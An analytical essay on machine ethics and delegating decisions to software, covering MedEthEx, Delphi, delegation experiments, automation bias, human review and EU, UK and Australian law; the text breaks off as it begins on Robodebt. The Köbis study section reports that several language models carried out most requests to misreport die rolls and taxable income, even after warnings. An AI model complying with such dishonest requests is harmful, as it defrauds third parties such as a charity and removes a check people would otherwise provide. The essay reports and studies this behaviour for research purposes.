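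This is an impressive result from four examples, but much of the judgement comes before the program starts. The doctor has to decide whether the refusal is fully autonomous, meaning that the patient understands his situation, is under no outside pressure such as lack of money, and is not moved by pain, medication or irrational fear. The man with the facial growth has resigned himself to being an outcast. If his doctor saw this as his settled outlook and not as depression, she would enter +2 instead of +1, and the program would recommend accepting his refusal. An interface provides questions to help users choose the scores, but someone still has to assess the man to answer them.

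### Two patients it would fail

A patient might refuse blood pressure tablets out of an irrational fear of pills, and so face some preventable harm. The program recommends that his doctor try again. She does, and he refuses for the same reason. Since none of the scores has changed, the program gives the same advice at every visit, even though by the tenth she is badgering him.

The fault is in the scores. Trying again counts as −1 for autonomy however often the doctor has already tried. If the tenth attempt counted as −2, accepting would be 3 ahead on autonomy, and the existing principle would require her to stop. But the program would then also make her stop trying with a patient who was about to die because of a false rumour.

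Suppose a man with infectious tuberculosis lives with his baby daughter and refuses antibiotics because of long-standing religious beliefs. He has the same scores as the religious patient in the training cases, so the program recommends that the doctor accept his refusal as final. Surely she should at least raise the matter once more, since he may infect the child.

The fault starts with the program's duties, which cover only harm to the patient. Counting the baby's illness as part of that harm would change nothing, because the harm score is already at its worst and the principle accepts a fully autonomous refusal however great the harm. That was reasonable when only the person refusing was at risk. The designers would have to add a separate duty to protect other people and get experts' verdicts on cases that involve it, so that the program could learn a narrower principle. With three levels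 of harm to others, the 18 possible cases would become 54.

### Where experts disagree

Anderson and colleagues say that their program can learn a principle only as far as ethicists agree about particular cases. They built an adviser partly because it can pass the decision to its user when experts disagree. The Andersons still held this view in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where they recommend keeping people involved when "the ethics is not agreed upon". They also want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on the people who design and build it.

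Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that declining to let a machine act is itself a moral choice. If self-driving cars would prevent many accidents, then keeping them off the road until ethicists agree leads to avoidable deaths. This is a good reply when delay does harm and the disagreement concerns a few rare cases. It is weaker when people disagree about the main purpose of the decision, as when residents argue over whether illness should count for more than time spent waiting.

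Agreement is also an uncertain guide to what is right. The verdicts used to train MedEthEx came from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views are said to reflect a general consensus. That consensus is fairly recent, because medicine used to be more paternalistic. A program trained on the judgements of an earlier generation of doctors might have advised them to keep pressing the religious patient.

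### Learning from everyone's verdicts

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, a language model trained to give a moral verdict on almost any situation a user described. Nobody had to write a principle, because Delphi learned from five existing collections of judgements. Several of these were drawn largely from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In one respect Delphi was closer than MedEthEx to McDowell's account, in which people learn to judge from examples and then judge new cases without a formula. But McDowell attributes their success to common human nature and a shared way of life, and Delphi had only short texts to learn from.

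*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) criticises Delphi for treating questions that aren't moral as if they were. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is medical advice rather than a moral judgement. The paper also objects that the descriptions Delphi judged left out most of the context on which a moral judgement depends. Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it reported what people think, but a system that answers "you shouldn't" is telling its user what to do. Talat and colleagues also object to averaging people's verdicts, because an average leaves out the argument through which moral views develop.

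The project's method of checking answers illustrates this last problem. Three people judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. If 60% of the population would accept an answer, a majority of three people picked at random would still reject it about 35% of the time. Whether they accepted or rejected it, the record would not show that the public was divided. MedEthEx avoided this by learning only from cases on which experts were thought to agree, but it could deal with only one kind of dilemma.

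General-purpose language models have since replaced systems like Delphi. They give fuller reasons, but their verdicts can still be inconsistent. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, compared several such models with a sample of Americans. The models had a stronger bias towards inaction than the people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Such a model might answer "no" both when an officer asks whether to offer the applicant a flat and when he asks whether to refuse her.

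Newer models may do better than the ones in that study, and an office can check by asking each question both ways. This check shows only whether the model's answers are consistent. A model that always gave illness priority over waiting time would pass, even if the town had decided the opposite.

### Sending hard cases to people

Many designers propose a compromise in which rules settle the clear cases and people decide the hard ones, but the system then has to recognise which cases are hard. Charisi and colleagues give some support to using rules for the clear cases. They think explicit rules work best in limited domains where designers can predict the situations that will arise, and they count it as an advantage that engineers can verify such a system before anyone uses it. Moor's distinction between clear and fuzzy standards suggests a similar division of labour between rules and people.

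Software can easily detect some kinds of difficult cases. The housing program could refer any application with a total within five points of 70, which would have included the applicant's 65, and any file with a missing date or two conflicting ones. A system trained on many people's verdicts could keep a record of how opinions varied, not just the majority view, and refer cases on which people were divided.

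A system can also refer cases that go beyond what it has learned. MedEthEx learned from four cases but answers all 18 with equal confidence, because it is designed to apply its principle until someone finds a counterexample. For 12 of the other 14 cases, its answers are safe if the original verdicts were right, because the reasons for the verdict are at least as strong as in a case the experts decided. For example, if the doctor should try again when some harm is at stake, she should also try again when the harm is severe and everything else is the same. In the remaining two cases, the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent harm without otherwise improving the patient's life. The program's answer, to try again, is sensible but a guess, and a more cautious version would refer both cases to the doctor.

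That version would still not refer the man with tuberculosis, because his scores match a training case exactly and he looks like the easiest patient. The baby makes his case hard, and the program has nowhere to record her. Fuller's truck raises the same problem, since a program that only checked whether something was a vehicle would exclude the memorial. To refer such cases, a system has to detect a relevant fact that nobody programmed it to look for. This is close to the ability that McDowell thought no one could write down as rules.

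Noticing that a case may be unusual is still easier than knowing what to do about it. A language model could read applicants' letters and flag anything the points rule does not mention. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applications are hard, and the model flags 40 of those along with 95 ordinary ones. Officers would read 135 files instead of 1,000, but ten hard cases would go through unread, probably the ones that looked most ordinary. If the council made the model more sensitive, it would miss fewer hard cases, but officers would have more files to read.

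Applicants can help, because they often know what is unusual about their own cases. The office could ask on its form whether the rule has missed anything and send every "yes" to an officer. Some people would answer "yes" without good reason, and others who should answer "yes" would not realise it or would not dare. The office would also have to decide what happens while a referred file waits. If the applicant stays in her damp flat until someone reads her file, she is no better off during those weeks, at least, than if the program had refused her.

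## Do people behave less responsibly when they delegate to machines?

The housing office relies on people to read referred files properly and to give its software honest instructions. Suppose a councillor wants a shorter waiting list before an election. He could tell the officers to lose some applications, but few people would want to give that order or carry it out. If he instead set a program's target to "shorten the list", the program might remove applicants without him having to say how.

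Experimenters have studied whether people who work through machines act worse, whether they feel less responsible, and whether others judge them less harshly. The answers can differ. For example, the councillor might behave worse and still feel guilty, or feel innocent while every resident blames him. These findings don't settle who is responsible, because people misjudge themselves and one another. Even if most residents blamed the software company, it might not be at fault.

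### Cheating at dice

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid Americans to report die rolls. Each participant saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls were the same for everyone and totalled 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The stakes are tiny, but earlier research has found that conduct in this task predicts some real behaviour, such as fare-dodging.

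In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to do it. The experimenters decided at random who did which, and gave different groups different ways of instructing the program.

| What the participant does | What counts as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the rolls herself | Every report matches the roll | about 95% |
| Writes a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 3, report 3" | Every rule gives the true number | about 75% |
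| Picks one of three sets of example reports to train the program | She picks the set in which every report is true | about 50% |
| Sets a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | She picks the position at the accuracy end | about 15% |

In a second study, with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. Among those who did, the percentages were almost the same as in the first study. The first study's results cannot be due to dishonest people being keener to delegate, because nobody in it had a choice. About half of those given the choice delegated whatever the method, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to do so when they could give vague instructions. People cheated more when the instructions were vague, but they did not seem to seek out the chance to give vague instructions.

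The percentages are not all directly comparable. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, and someone who moved it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. A person choosing at random would have had a 14% chance of counting as honest with the dial and a 33% chance with the training sets. Part of the gap between 50% and 15% may therefore reflect the number of options. This probably does not explain the whole pattern, because Köbis and colleagues found the same main results when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

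### Plausible deniability

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by plausible deniability, which a person has when she can get a dishonest result without plainly asking for it. People dislike seeing themselves as dishonest or having others see them that way, and this discourages cheating. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can hardly avoid noticing that she is ordering a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the program to produce the false report.

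This explanation fits the differences between the three kinds of instruction. It doesn't account for the fall in honesty from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules, which Köbis and colleagues had not predicted. Perhaps it is easier to enter a false rule once than to report false numbers repeatedly while looking at the true ones, but the experiment did not test this. The training sets and the dial also gave people ready-made dishonest options. Some participants may have inferred from this that the experimenters did not mind cheating, in which case they were responding to apparent permission as well as to deniability.

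Deniability affects what a person can tell herself and others, but it does not make her less responsible. False reports were the only way to raise the profit in this game. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a program would do after training on each set of examples, the most common answer was correct for every set. A participant who chose profit could therefore have known that she was asking for false reports.

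The council already has reason to prefer explicit rules because other people can inspect them, and the experiment gives it another. A councillor who had to write "refuse anyone who has moved house" would have to face what he was doing. But the experiment put only 25 cents at stake, and this might not restrain him when the stake was an election.

### Orders to people and to language models

People can now instruct a language model in ordinary sentences, as they would a colleague. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for reporting the rolls, one set for a person and another for a chatbot. Based on what participants said they wanted, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with written rules. There was no clear evidence that participants asked chatbots to cheat more than they asked people to.

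Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out written instructions for reporting die rolls, and paid them extra for reporting what the writer had wanted. They also gave the instructions to language models. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Many of the people, however, refused to cheat and reported the true rolls, even though they lost the extra pay.

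A fourth study replaced the dice with earnings from a sorting task. Participants owed a 35% tax on the income they declared, which went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. On average, they intended machines to declare 83% of their income and people to declare 85%, a small but statistically significant difference. The language models again carried out more of the dishonest instructions than people did. Across the two tasks, people carried out about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, and the models about 60 to 95%.

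Delegating to a machine can therefore lead to more cheating even if people give it no worse orders than they would give a human subordinate, because the subordinate might have refused. Zacka points out that some officials question instructions. If the councillor told ten officers to lose applications, at least one would probably object, but a program given the same order might carry it out.

The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones, which might refuse more or fewer of these requests. Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings, but in the dice game, three of the four models still cheated in most cases after reminders that dishonesty is wrong. They mostly stopped only when the user's own message ended with an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, which a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add.

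Giving people the option to do the work themselves might prevent some of this cheating, since 74% of participants in both the dice and the tax study said they would prefer to do such a task themselves in future. But letting people choose their agent can make cheating worse. In a further study, participants who picked an agent after seeing its past reports preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

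### Paying into a common fund

Working through a machine can also make people more cooperative. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025), Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues put 460 people into 115 groups of four. Each person received 40 coins and could pay some into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 80 coins, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 50% chance that everyone would lose their remaining coins.

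If each member of a group pays 2 coins a round, the group reaches the target exactly and each member ends up with 20. If nobody pays anything, each member has an even chance of keeping 40 coins or none, which also averages 20. Cooperation is therefore safer but no more profitable on average. People do worst when they pay into a fund that still falls short.

In some groups, members chose their own payments each round. In the others, each member programmed an agent before the game and could not change it during play. They filled in a table with the agent's first-round payment and its response to each average amount the others might pay, and chose a total at which it would switch to a second set of responses. Terrucha and colleagues also varied the possible payments, so that some groups could choose only 0, 2 or 4 coins a round while others could choose any whole number from 0 to 4.

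With three options, the groups with agents paid in more than the groups that played for themselves. They paid in about 92 coins on average in the first game, well above the target, but did not reach the target significantly more often. With five options, contributions did not differ significantly, but only about half of the groups with agents reached the target of 80 coins, compared with 91% of the groups that played for themselves. The totals of the groups with agents varied widely, and many fell short even when the average was close to the target. Someone playing for herself can notice in the eighth round that the fund is slightly short and make up the difference, but an agent can do so only if its owner planned for it.

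### Precommitment

Terrucha and colleagues draw on earlier work that treats such agents as a means of precommitment, which is binding oneself to a course of action before the temptation to abandon it arises. A player who sees someone else pay nothing in the third round may stop paying out of anger. An agent's owner has to decide how it will respond before anyone has angered her, and then stick to that decision. She can still make the payments depend on what others do. Only 16 of the 284 people with agents programmed them to make the same payment whatever happened after the first round.

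After the first game, Terrucha and colleagues had the groups play a second, unannounced game. People whose agents had failed in the first game raised their contributions, while groups that had played for themselves and failed tended to contribute less than those that had succeeded. This suggests that agents help people stay cooperative after a disappointment, but the comparison includes only seven failed groups without agents, against 29 with them. People with agents could also see how others had programmed theirs, so they had a better chance of recognising that a low contribution was a miscalculation rather than selfishness.

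Group members could precommit without a machine by putting written instructions in a sealed envelope for a clerk to carry out, and they would be equally bound. Terrucha and colleagues did not include such a group, so their experiment cannot show how much of the effect comes from using software and how much from deciding in advance. Pencolé's comparison of a rule with a promise people once made to themselves also implies that precommitment doesn't require a machine, since people made and kept such promises long before computers.

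The results are compatible with those of Köbis and colleagues. Participants in the fund game had to enter low payments in a table to hold back coins, which left them little deniability. The dial in the dice game let participants cheat without stating the dishonest step. The tasks also differ morally, because paying nothing into the fund may be a reasonable bet, while reporting a six after rolling a one is a lie. Clear instructions do not fully prevent cheating, since people who wrote explicit rules in the dice game still cheated more than those who reported for themselves.

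### When the other person uses a machine

Delegation may also change how others treat the person who delegates. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five short games in pairs. ChatGPT sometimes decided for one member of the pair, but that person still received the resulting money, so anyone who treated ChatGPT ungenerously was taking money from a person.

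Participants chose to trust their partner 74% of the time when the partner decided for herself and 62% of the time when ChatGPT decided for her. Cooperation also fell, from 56% to 49%, in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by not cooperating but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. The effect appeared even when a random draw had put ChatGPT in charge, so participants were not just punishing their partners for choosing to delegate.

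When participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards a person. They delegated slightly more often when their partner would not know about it (41% of decisions) than when the partner would (38%). An office might therefore keep quiet about its software in the hope that applicants will trust it more, but applicants who don't know that a program counted their years of waiting cannot ask how it did so.

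### Who gets the blame?

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reports a 2019 experiment in which 149 people at a German university worked on ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's payment. The agent was another person for about half of them and, for the rest, an algorithm that made errors at the same rate as the people in the room. The person whose payment was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and chose an amount for each possible outcome before learning which had occurred.

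On average, participants rewarded decision-makers even after a failure. In the machine group, they gave a decision-maker €0.85 if the failure came from her own answers and €1.30 if she had delegated to the algorithm and it had failed. In the human group, the corresponding amounts were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. Delegating made no significant difference to rewards for success in either group.

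Feier and colleagues conclude that people can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. But they measured payments, so their finding concerns how others judge a person rather than how guilty that person feels. The evidence for a contrast between machines and people is also weak, because the difference in the machine group was barely statistically significant and they did not test whether it was larger than the difference in the human group.

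Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, seem to find the opposite. In four studies, they asked 1,801 people to imagine a bank employee who handles loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. An investigation finds that the team made a mistake, but not which member caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the employee bore all of it. The employee was "you" in some versions and somebody else in others.

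| The team's mistake | The employee | Average share, paired with AI | Average share, paired with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating against applicants (first study) | You | 48 | 41 |
| Falsifying customers' finances | Somebody else | about 65 | 51 |
| Putting wrong file numbers on applications | Somebody else | 65 | 54 |
| Lending more than customers could repay | You | 59 | 48 |
| Discriminating against applicants (fourth study) | Somebody else | 64 | 55 |
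| Discriminating against applicants (fourth study) | You | 56 | 45 |

The employee's share was higher with an AI partner, although in the first study it was still slightly below half. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference partly to participants' belief that the employee had more freedom to act independently than the AI. In the second study, this belief accounted for a little under half of the effect. How much of a mind participants saw in the AI did not explain their answers. The researchers did not preregister their hypotheses, but they found the effect in all four studies.

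These findings need not conflict, because Feier and colleagues compared a person who delegated with one who did the work, while Nyilasy and colleagues asked how two partners should share responsibility. Suppose people would give the housing officer 10 units of blame for a mistake he made alone. If he relied on a colleague, they might give each of them 10. If he relied on a program, they might give him 8 and the program 4. He would then get less blame than if he had acted alone, as in the puzzle experiment, but his share would be two-thirds instead of the half he would bear with a colleague, as in the loan studies.

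The situations also differ in ways that could affect blame. In the puzzle experiment, participants judged someone who had chosen to hand over a whole task, and they knew the algorithm was as good as a person. In the loan studies, the bank had put the team together, and nobody knew what had gone wrong.

The scale in the loan studies let participants divide responsibility only between the employee and the software. A participant who thought that the bank's managers were at fault, and that software cannot be responsible for anything, could only have assigned the blame to the employee. That answer would help make the employee what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, even if the participant did not believe the employee had done anything wrong. A high score therefore shows how people divide responsibility when they have to choose between a worker and a machine, not whether the worker had the control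 and knowledge that would make her blameworthy.

### Do people feel less responsible?

There is less evidence about people's own feelings. Participants who imagined themselves as the bank employee accepted more responsibility when their partner was an AI system, which counts against the idea that working with a machine makes people feel innocent. But the job and the mistake were imaginary, and a real employee with a career to protect might answer differently.

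Köbis and colleagues asked people who had delegated how guilty and responsible they felt, but found no clearly interpretable pattern. Feier and colleagues describe an experiment by Christina Strobel and Oliver Kirchkamp in which participants could share a selfish decision with either a person or a machine. Feelings of guilt and responsibility did not differ significantly between the two. The idea that deniability eases people's consciences is therefore mostly an inference from their behavior.

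Some people may delegate because they feel the responsibility strongly. In *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, which did not involve machines, Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026) asked participants which of two circles contained more dots. Each answer affected either the participant's own pay or the whole group's. Participants were equally accurate in both cases but less confident when others' pay was at stake, and this remained true in a version that told them how accurate they had been. When they could delegate, they did so more often for decisions that affected the group, and their lower confidence was enough to explain this.

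The puzzle experiment fits this explanation. People who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate, and they did not choose the machine significantly more often than the person, even though others seemed to judge them less harshly for relying on it. An officer who passes a difficult file to a program may likewise be worried about harming the applicant rather than trying to avoid blame. Delegating may still be the wrong choice, since he may be a better judge of the file than he thinks.

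### A machine that checks the rules

People may judge a company differently when a machine enforces its moral rules. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) asked participants to imagine a company that wants to make its products ethically and has either an AI system or an executive check that it does. In the first of five studies, intention to buy the company's running shoes averaged 4.9 on a seven-point scale when an AI did the checking and 4.5 when an executive did. The AI also had an advantage in studies about milk, T-shirts and a bank.

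Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people suspect a human checker of ulterior motives. In the bank study, participants attributed weaker ulterior motives to the AI, and this statistically accounted for part of its advantage. A more direct test did not support the explanation. The researchers told some participants that the checker had previously put profit before ethics, expecting this to remove the AI's advantage, but the advantage stayed about the same. They suggest that people's suspicion of human checkers is too deep for one sentence to close the gap with the AI. Alternatively, motives may matter less than the researchers thought.

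The comparison also put the human checker at a disadvantage. In most of these studies the checker was an executive whose pay depended on company profit, so he had an obvious reason to overlook abuses. An independent inspector might have done better against the AI.

The last study left out the executive and compared applying rules with making them. Participants rated whether a person or an AI would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher numbers favoured the AI. The average was 47 when the job was to apply labour standards that the company had already adopted, and 34 when the job was to decide what the standards should be. Participants therefore favoured the person in both cases, but only slightly when the job was to apply the standards. The distinction between applying and choosing rules also matters in the philosophical arguments against delegation.

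The company that instructs an AI checker still wants to make a profit, even if the checker has no bonus to protect. The language models in the dice game also gained nothing from cheating, yet most of them cheated almost every time someone told them to. If the company set its checker to approve enough factories to meet demand, the checker's lack of motives would not protect the workers. The five studies did not cover who should be held responsible for a factory that the AI wrongly approved, and a shopper's willingness to buy the shoes would not answer that question.

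## Does human review keep responsibility with people?

A council worried about careless delegation can have an officer approve every letter before it goes out. Formally, a person then makes each decision, and the applicant knows whom to ask about hers. But the officer could approve her refusal without being able to tell that it was wrong.

### What a reviewer needs

To be responsible for that refusal in more than name, the officer needed information, time, competence and the power to overrule the program. He had to be able to see that the program counted her years from the day she registered her new address. If he had 200 letters to approve in a seven-hour day, he had about two minutes for each. He also had to know the council's rule well enough to find that date odd, and be able to change 65 to 70. An officer who lacks only the power to overrule keeps some responsibility because he can still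 protest, which he couldn't do without the information.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls a system quasi-automated if people only rubber-stamp the results of an otherwise automated process. One of his examples is border police who search passengers picked out by an algorithm from travel records and social media. Officers can in theory ignore a suggestion, but Wagner thinks this is very unlikely, partly because police use the searches to test the algorithm. His evidence includes conversations with people who know the field, so this is more a plausible report than a measurement. He has firmer figures on time. The European Union's border agency has said that a guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Drivers of partly self-driving cars need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to drive adequately.

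Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation: too little time, poor qualifications, missing information, no real authority to change the result, a lack of support for people doing draining work, a system that makes the reviewer adapt to it, and heavy legal liability. Liability is a doubtful sign on its own, since surgeons carry a lot of it and also have a great deal of control. Heavy liability is worrying when the reviewer has little power.

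He adds that a reviewer who very rarely disagrees with the machine probably lacks real agency. That depends on how good the machine is. If the housing program gets one file in 100 wrong, a perfect reviewer would overrule it in 1% of cases, and so could a lazy one who chose files at random. The council could tell them apart by adding files with known mistakes and counting how many each reviewer catches.

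### Moral buffers and crumple zones

A reviewer with all the necessary powers may still not feel that the decision is theirs. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that a computer interface can become a moral buffer that lets people distance themselves from their actions. Her example is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommended it only for consultation. But if its advice is consistently accurate, overworked staff may start to follow it by default, and a doctor who ends life support can tell herself that the computer made the decision.

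Cummings's evidence for the buffer is mostly indirect. She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which participants believed they were giving someone electric shocks. By her account, 70% refused when they could see the person and only 35% when they could not. This suggests that distance matters, but the participants were obeying a human experimenter rather than a machine. In the later experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp, participants did not feel significantly less guilty with a machine as their partner than with a human.

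A moral crumple zone makes people look more responsible than they are, unlike a moral buffer, which leads them to underestimate their responsibility. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation, just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error as the main cause. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to judge its level from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. Elish accepts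 that the operators made things worse. She objects to the public's focus on them alone, because designers, managers and regulators had also shaped what they could see and do.

A second case she discusses is harder to judge. In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a programme on her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety culture. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors did not charge the company. She was at fault, but she may also have taken blame that belonged to others.

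One officer can be in both positions. He may feel that the computer refused the applicant while the council tells her that he did.

### Do reviewers notice mistakes?

Automation bias may lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine did not point it out. Cummings describes a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored gauges with an automated aid. Of 40 participants, 39 followed wrong advice, although they could have checked it against other evidence. A year later, the same researchers told some participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their strategies and results, and these participants made fewer errors of both kinds. Answerability can therefore make people check more carefully, at least when they can see the evidence, but it would not have helped a housing officer whose screen did not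 show the starting date.

Training helps too, but it does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced chose correctly 82% and 46% of the time, so even they erred more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

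*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants received a prediction that clashed with other evidence, and were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The researchers therefore found no automation bias, but because they tested whether people trust algorithms more than experts, participants could still have trusted both too much.

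The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. Participants did this whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, but the civil servants in the third experiment did not. They took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

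Human reviewers may fail to correct a biased system. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) had 1,400 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany make lending or hiring decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The study did not test public officials, who may have different priorities.

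Even a conscientious reviewer might miss such a bias, because discrimination usually shows up in a comparison of many decisions and a reviewer sees one file at a time. The housing officer could find nothing odd in any single total and never learn that the program had taken points from everyone who moved. Someone would have to compare results across applicants, as part of what Kuflik calls background oversight.

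### Can a review requirement make things worse?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 40 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies ask. He also argues that the policies make flawed and controversial algorithms look legitimate, because an agency can point to a human reviewer instead of showing that the system is good enough to use. This makes it easier for the agency and its supplier to avoid answering for harm.

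An invented example shows how these two faults can combine. Suppose officers working by hand would make 300 mistakes in 10,000 housing decisions, and a new program would make 500. The council would probably reject the program on those figures, but it approves the purchase after the supplier promises that an officer will review every result. Reviewers catch 150 mistakes and add none, which leaves 350. Review has helped 150 applicants, but the council makes 50 more mistakes than it would have made without the program, which it bought because of the promised review.

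The best reply is that this depends on what the council would have done without review. If it would have bought the program anyway, abolishing review would raise the number of mistakes from 350 to 500. A reviewer can also listen to the applicant and explain what happened, which may do some good that an error count doesn't measure. Poor review might be a reason to give reviewers more time and better information, and to stop anyone from citing review as proof that a system is safe.

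Green (2022) accounts for much of this by recommending institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed human review works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve that justification before the agency could adopt the system. In the example, the council would have to test its reviewers before buying the program, and would find that they catch 150 of 500 mistakes. The proposal relies on the approving body getting honest information, which government departments do not always supply.

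### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Because of the word "solely", an organisation might hope to avoid the rule by adding a human signature. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidance from 2017, which Wagner quotes, by requiring that oversight be more than "a token gesture" and that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision.

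In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding the article. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a woman's credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could say it had decided nothing, while the lender often couldn't explain the score. By similar reasoning, the housing program's total might count as the decision if officers nearly always follow it. The council could answer that the case concerned two separate companies, or that a national law authorises its program.

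Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing each case. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding who gets public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

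The AI Act would probably apply to a learned model that decided who was eligible for housing support. It would probably not apply to the points program that led to the applicant losing her flat, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British version of Article 22 with looser rules, which allow most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation informs the person, lets her comment on and contest the result, and provides human intervention if she asks. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as medical records, which might protect an applicant with asthma. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what is meaningful. For many people, human review now comes after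 the decision instead of before it, and only if they ask, which they have little reason to do if they don't know a mistake was made.

An Australian case raised the more basic question of whether a computer's output is a decision at all. In 2014, the tax office sent a man named Pintarich a letter offering to settle his debt for about A$839,000, which it said included interest. An official had entered details into a computer template, and no one reviewed the letter it produced. Pintarich paid, and the office then demanded more interest. In 2018, the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. No official had concluded that Pintarich should be let off the interest, so the letter expressed no decision.

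The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, and that people should be able to rely on what an office sends them. His view is fairer to the recipient, who can't know what anyone was thinking. The majority's view could also make it harder to challenge an automated refusal, since an office might claim that there was no decision to review. Parliament can prevent this. Australia's social security law already treats a decision by an authorised computer program as a decision of the head of the department, though it doesn't require anyone to check the decision.

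### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover supposed benefit overpayments, some dating back to 2010. The Department of Human Services developed it, and the Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015. As LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* describes, the department took each person's annual income figure from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year. An automated process then compared this average with what the person had declared each fortnight and raised a debt if they differed.

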